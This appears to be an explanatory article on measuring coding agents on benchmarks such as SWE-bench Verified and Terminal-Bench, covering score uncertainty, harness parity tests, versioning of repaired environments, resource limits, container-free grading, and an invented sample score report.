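If evaluators publish a verdict for every instance, a reader can calculate both models' scores on the instances they share, even if the evaluators excluded different ones. The verdicts also show how often the models disagree, which helps a reader judge whether a small lead could be due to chance.

The standard error of the gap between two models' solved-instance counts is roughly the square root of the number of instances on which they disagree. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 disagree on at least 11 instances in Vals AI's ranking, so the standard error is at least 3.3 instances, which is larger than Claude's lead of three.

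### What current leaderboards publish

| | SWE-bench's common-scaffold ranking | Epoch AI | Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 from Verified | 484 from Verified | 89 |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Its own by default, with some results from Claude Code and Codex | The entrant's choice |
| Record of changes | Scaffold release number | Dated log with version numbers | Dataset version |

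SWE-bench uses one configuration for all models but warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. In 1.x, models write commands as text for the scaffold to extract, while in 2.x they issue them as tool calls. The temperature setting also changed, from zero where possible to each model's default.

GPT-5 Mini's scores suggest that this warning matters. Epoch AI quotes a leaderboard score of 59.9%, apparently from release 1.x. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, lists an official result of 56.3% with release 2.1.0. Random variation could account for some of the 3.6-point difference.

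SWE-bench's command for checking the registry catches a missing image before a run begins, but not a broken one, so it doesn't replace the reference replay.

Epoch AI publishes its token limits, its network policy, the number of exclusions and the typical reasons for them. When it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new version number, re-evaluated important models and removed older results from its default graph.

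Terminal-Bench has the strictest rules for entrants. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five attempts per task, one dataset version and the standard time and resource settings. Harbor makes the submitted results public so that reviewers can inspect them. SWE-bench evaluators could adopt nearly all of this, although five attempts would cost five times as much as one.

### Harbor's parity tests

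Moving a benchmark to a new harness can change scores even if the tasks stay the same. To check for this, Harbor uses *parity tests*, which run the same agent and model through both harnesses and compare the results. Before the test, the reference solutions must pass on every task, and the agent version, model version, commands and prompts must match.

SWE-bench Verified reached Harbor in two steps. Developers first converted it for Terminal-Bench's older software and then moved that version to Harbor.

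| Comparison | Model | Earlier harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to Terminal-Bench software | o4-mini | 53.11% | 53.11% |
| Original to Terminal-Bench software | Claude Opus 4 | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Original to Terminal-Bench software | Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Terminal-Bench software to Harbor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Official leaderboard run to Harbor | GPT-5 Mini | 56.3% | 54.5% |

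The first four comparisons list 500 tasks. The last covers 499 because `scikit-learn-14710` repeatedly had problems on the cloud provider Daytona. Leaving it out can change a score by only about 0.2 points, so it can't explain the 1.8-point gap.

The difference between 70.0% and 68.6% is seven tasks. If each figure comes from one run, a gap this size is ordinary, because two runs of the same model on the same harness typically differ by about two points.

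The GPT-5 Mini result does not meet Harbor's own standard, which counts two harnesses as matching if the ranges of their scores overlap. The official side has only one run, at 56.3%. Harbor's three runs averaged 54.5% with a standard error of 0.7 points. The highest of three runs can be at most two standard errors above their average, which here is about 56%, so the ranges don't overlap.

This doesn't prove that Harbor's version is faulty. If two harnesses are identical, a single run on one will fall outside the range of three runs on the other about half the time. With three runs on each, Harbor's preferred number, the ranges will fail to overlap by chance only 10% of the time. But if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, checking for overlap would detect a true shift of two points less than 40% of the time.

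Equal totals can also hide differences in which tasks were solved. Claude Opus 4's 66.4% corresponds to 332 solved tasks on each side, but they may not be the same 332. Harbor's procedure for mismatched scores includes listing the tasks that only one side solved. If one side has many more of these than the other, the conversion is probably at fault. This list would be useful even when the totals match.

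A parity test can't detect faults that both harnesses share, such as a broken library in a common image. It also covers only the agents tested. A harness with a low memory limit could match the original's results for an agent that uses little memory but run out of memory with one that runs large test suites.

A report should state the number of runs, as the 53.11% score shows. Each of 500 tasks is worth 0.2 points, so a single run over 500 tasks can't produce that score. It must be an average of several runs or be based on a different number of tasks.

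### Freezing or repairing old environments

Benchmark maintainers who find a broken environment can leave it alone, so that new scores stay comparable with old ones, or repair it and make the old scores outdated.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over several sessions, treats any edit to its harness, tests or container recipes after release as a new experiment. This protects earlier results, and nobody has to pay to rerun old models. However, the default image names end in `latest`, so the name alone wouldn't show that an image had changed.

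The argument for repairing faults is that they keep producing wrong verdicts if they are left in a frozen benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after researchers fixed faults in the benchmark and used a less restrictive scaffold.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after 28 of its tasks were repaired, to measure how much repairs can change a ranking. Scores changed by up to 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most and moved up three places. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agents near the top gained more than the weakest because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard. Scores from the old version are therefore a poor guide to scores on the new one, even though the order stayed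 mostly the same.

Terminal-Bench now repairs tasks continuously and uses the version number to show which old results remain valid. In version 4.1.2, for example:

- The 4 changes when the agent's tasks or environment change, so evaluators must run the models again.
- The 1 changes when only the grading changes, so they can regrade saved work.
- The 2 changes for small corrections that leave old scores valid.

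Artificial Analysis used the second option when version 4.1 corrected the graders. It regraded the saved output of earlier attempts instead of paying for new ones. It kept the old score where the new graders couldn't grade an attempt, or where the difference came only from variation between grading runs.

This system suits SWE-bench well because a model's patch is a small text file that evaluators can easily keep. After repairing a test list or a grading image, they could regrade every saved patch. They would have to rerun the agents only if the repair changed what an agent can see or do.

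Repairing a benchmark under a new version number is the better policy, provided that the old images remain available so that old scores can be reproduced. Readers then need the exact version as well as the benchmark's name. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Shaw (2026) advises developers to report the version with their scores while the tasks are still changing.

### Identical hardware or reported differences

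Entrants should run under identical conditions because an advantage for one of them can change the ranking. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit because they had not used the standard time limits. The new results, with the correct limits, put OB-1 back in first place, but nobody could know until the second run that the time limits had not decided the order.

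Some conditions are easy to copy. *Claw-SWE-Bench* gives every scaffold the same images, one hour and, where the scaffold supports it, at most 300 turns. *SWE-Opt* measures speed, so it goes further and ties each container to one processor core, limits its memory to 30 GB and runs all the tests on the same laptop.

Keeping all the hardware identical is much harder. Anthropic calls this the ideal but acknowledges it may not be practical, because the hardware that runs the model also affects the results. A model's developer can reserve machines for an evaluation, while an outside tester has to use the shared public API.

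A shared limit can also favour faster agents. Buchanan and colleagues call any fixed budget arbitrary, because a slow agent may catch up when given more time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids much of this problem by allowing eight hours per task, which leading models rarely or never use up. Longer limits cost more, and they hide differences in efficiency unless the evaluator also reports time and tokens. On that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

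Evaluators can easily match the images, container limits and network rules, so they have few good reasons not to. They can report the processors and the model's API instead of matching them. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their settings, because scores varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings on Terminal-Bench, and ordinary statistical error adds to that.

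The 3-point threshold is only a rule of thumb for SWE-bench, where more memory had a smaller effect.

### Grading without containers

Another way to avoid broken test environments is to judge patches without running tests. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this by reading the code. The model receives the issue, the reference patch and the candidate patch, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect. A separate agent searches the repository to investigate each question. The model then combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the candidate patch is to be correct.

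In one Matplotlib example, a correct patch looked quite different from the developers' version. Dockerless scored it 0.996, while an earlier model that didn't inspect the repository scored it 0.035.

The team compared Dockerless with test results on 776 patches. Its AUC was 81.0 on patches from SWE-bench Verified and 72.1 on patches from several other programming languages. *AUC* is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 50 and a perfect judge 100.

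This is accurate enough to be useful in training, where many noisy judgments can still improve a model. A small model trained with Dockerless as its judge scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for one trained with real tests. Zeng and colleagues measured both scores by running tests in Docker.

An AUC of 81 is too low for ranking models. If the scores of correct and incorrect patches follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off classifies about 73% of patches correctly. A true gap of 10 points between two models would then appear as less than 5. The errors could also favour a model whose patches happen to resemble the developers'.

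Dockerless saves the work of building environments, but faulty tests may still have affected its judgments because its training examples came from test verdicts. It also needs a reference patch, and it took about three minutes to judge each patch, longer than running the tests.

An agent can do without the project's environment more easily than a grader can. Zeng and colleagues ran four leading models in a plain Ubuntu container, without the project's libraries or test tools, and then graded the patches with the normal tests. Solve rates fell by 7.1 points on average. GPT-5.4 lost between 3.0 and 4.0 points depending on the benchmark, while the largest loss for any model was 13.9 points. Because removing the environment changes the gaps between models, a report has to state whether the agent had access to it.

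### A complete score report

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) records the image digest, grader version, prompt hash and random-seed policy for each release. The example below adds the control runs, exclusions and crashes. The model and all the figures are invented.

The model solved 412, 405, 409, 415 and 404 of the 498 remaining instances in five runs, an average of 409.

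| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, dataset revision `c41f9a2` |
| Model | Example-1, version of 3 November 2026, default temperature, no fixed seed |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent 2.1.0, with the prompt and settings published |
| Harness | SWE-bench 5.0.2, with a new run name for each run |
| Images | 500 digests in `images.json`, with copies in a public registry |
| Machines | x86_64, 32 cores, 128 GB of memory, eight containers at a time |
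| Resources per container | Guaranteed: 4 GB and 2 cores. Maximum: 12 GB and 4 cores |
| Time limit | Two hours per attempt |
| Network | Agent: model API only. Grading: open |
| Repository history | Nothing later than the issue |
| Control runs | 10 November 2026, three reference runs and three empty-patch runs per instance. The reference patch passed every time on 498 instances, and the empty patch failed every time on all 500 |
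| Excluded instances | `psf__requests-2317` (reference patch passed twice in three runs, outside server timed out) and `sphinx-doc__sphinx-10466` (passed twice in three runs, cause unknown) |
| Evaluation runs | Five, from 11 to 15 November 2026, for 2,490 attempts |
| Crash rule, set on 9 November | If the machine or the model API fails, retry up to twice, then count a failure. If the agent exceeds a memory or time limit, grade the patch it leaves |
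| Crashes | 11 attempts retried, all of which then finished. 15 attempts exceeded a limit, and 4 of their patches passed |
| Subset score | 82.1% (409 of 498) |
| Full-set score | 81.8% with both exclusions as failures, and at most 82.2% |
| Standard error | 0.4 points from variation between runs, or 1.5 points including the choice of tasks |
| Results per instance | All 2,490 verdicts, with patches, test logs and records of the agent's work |
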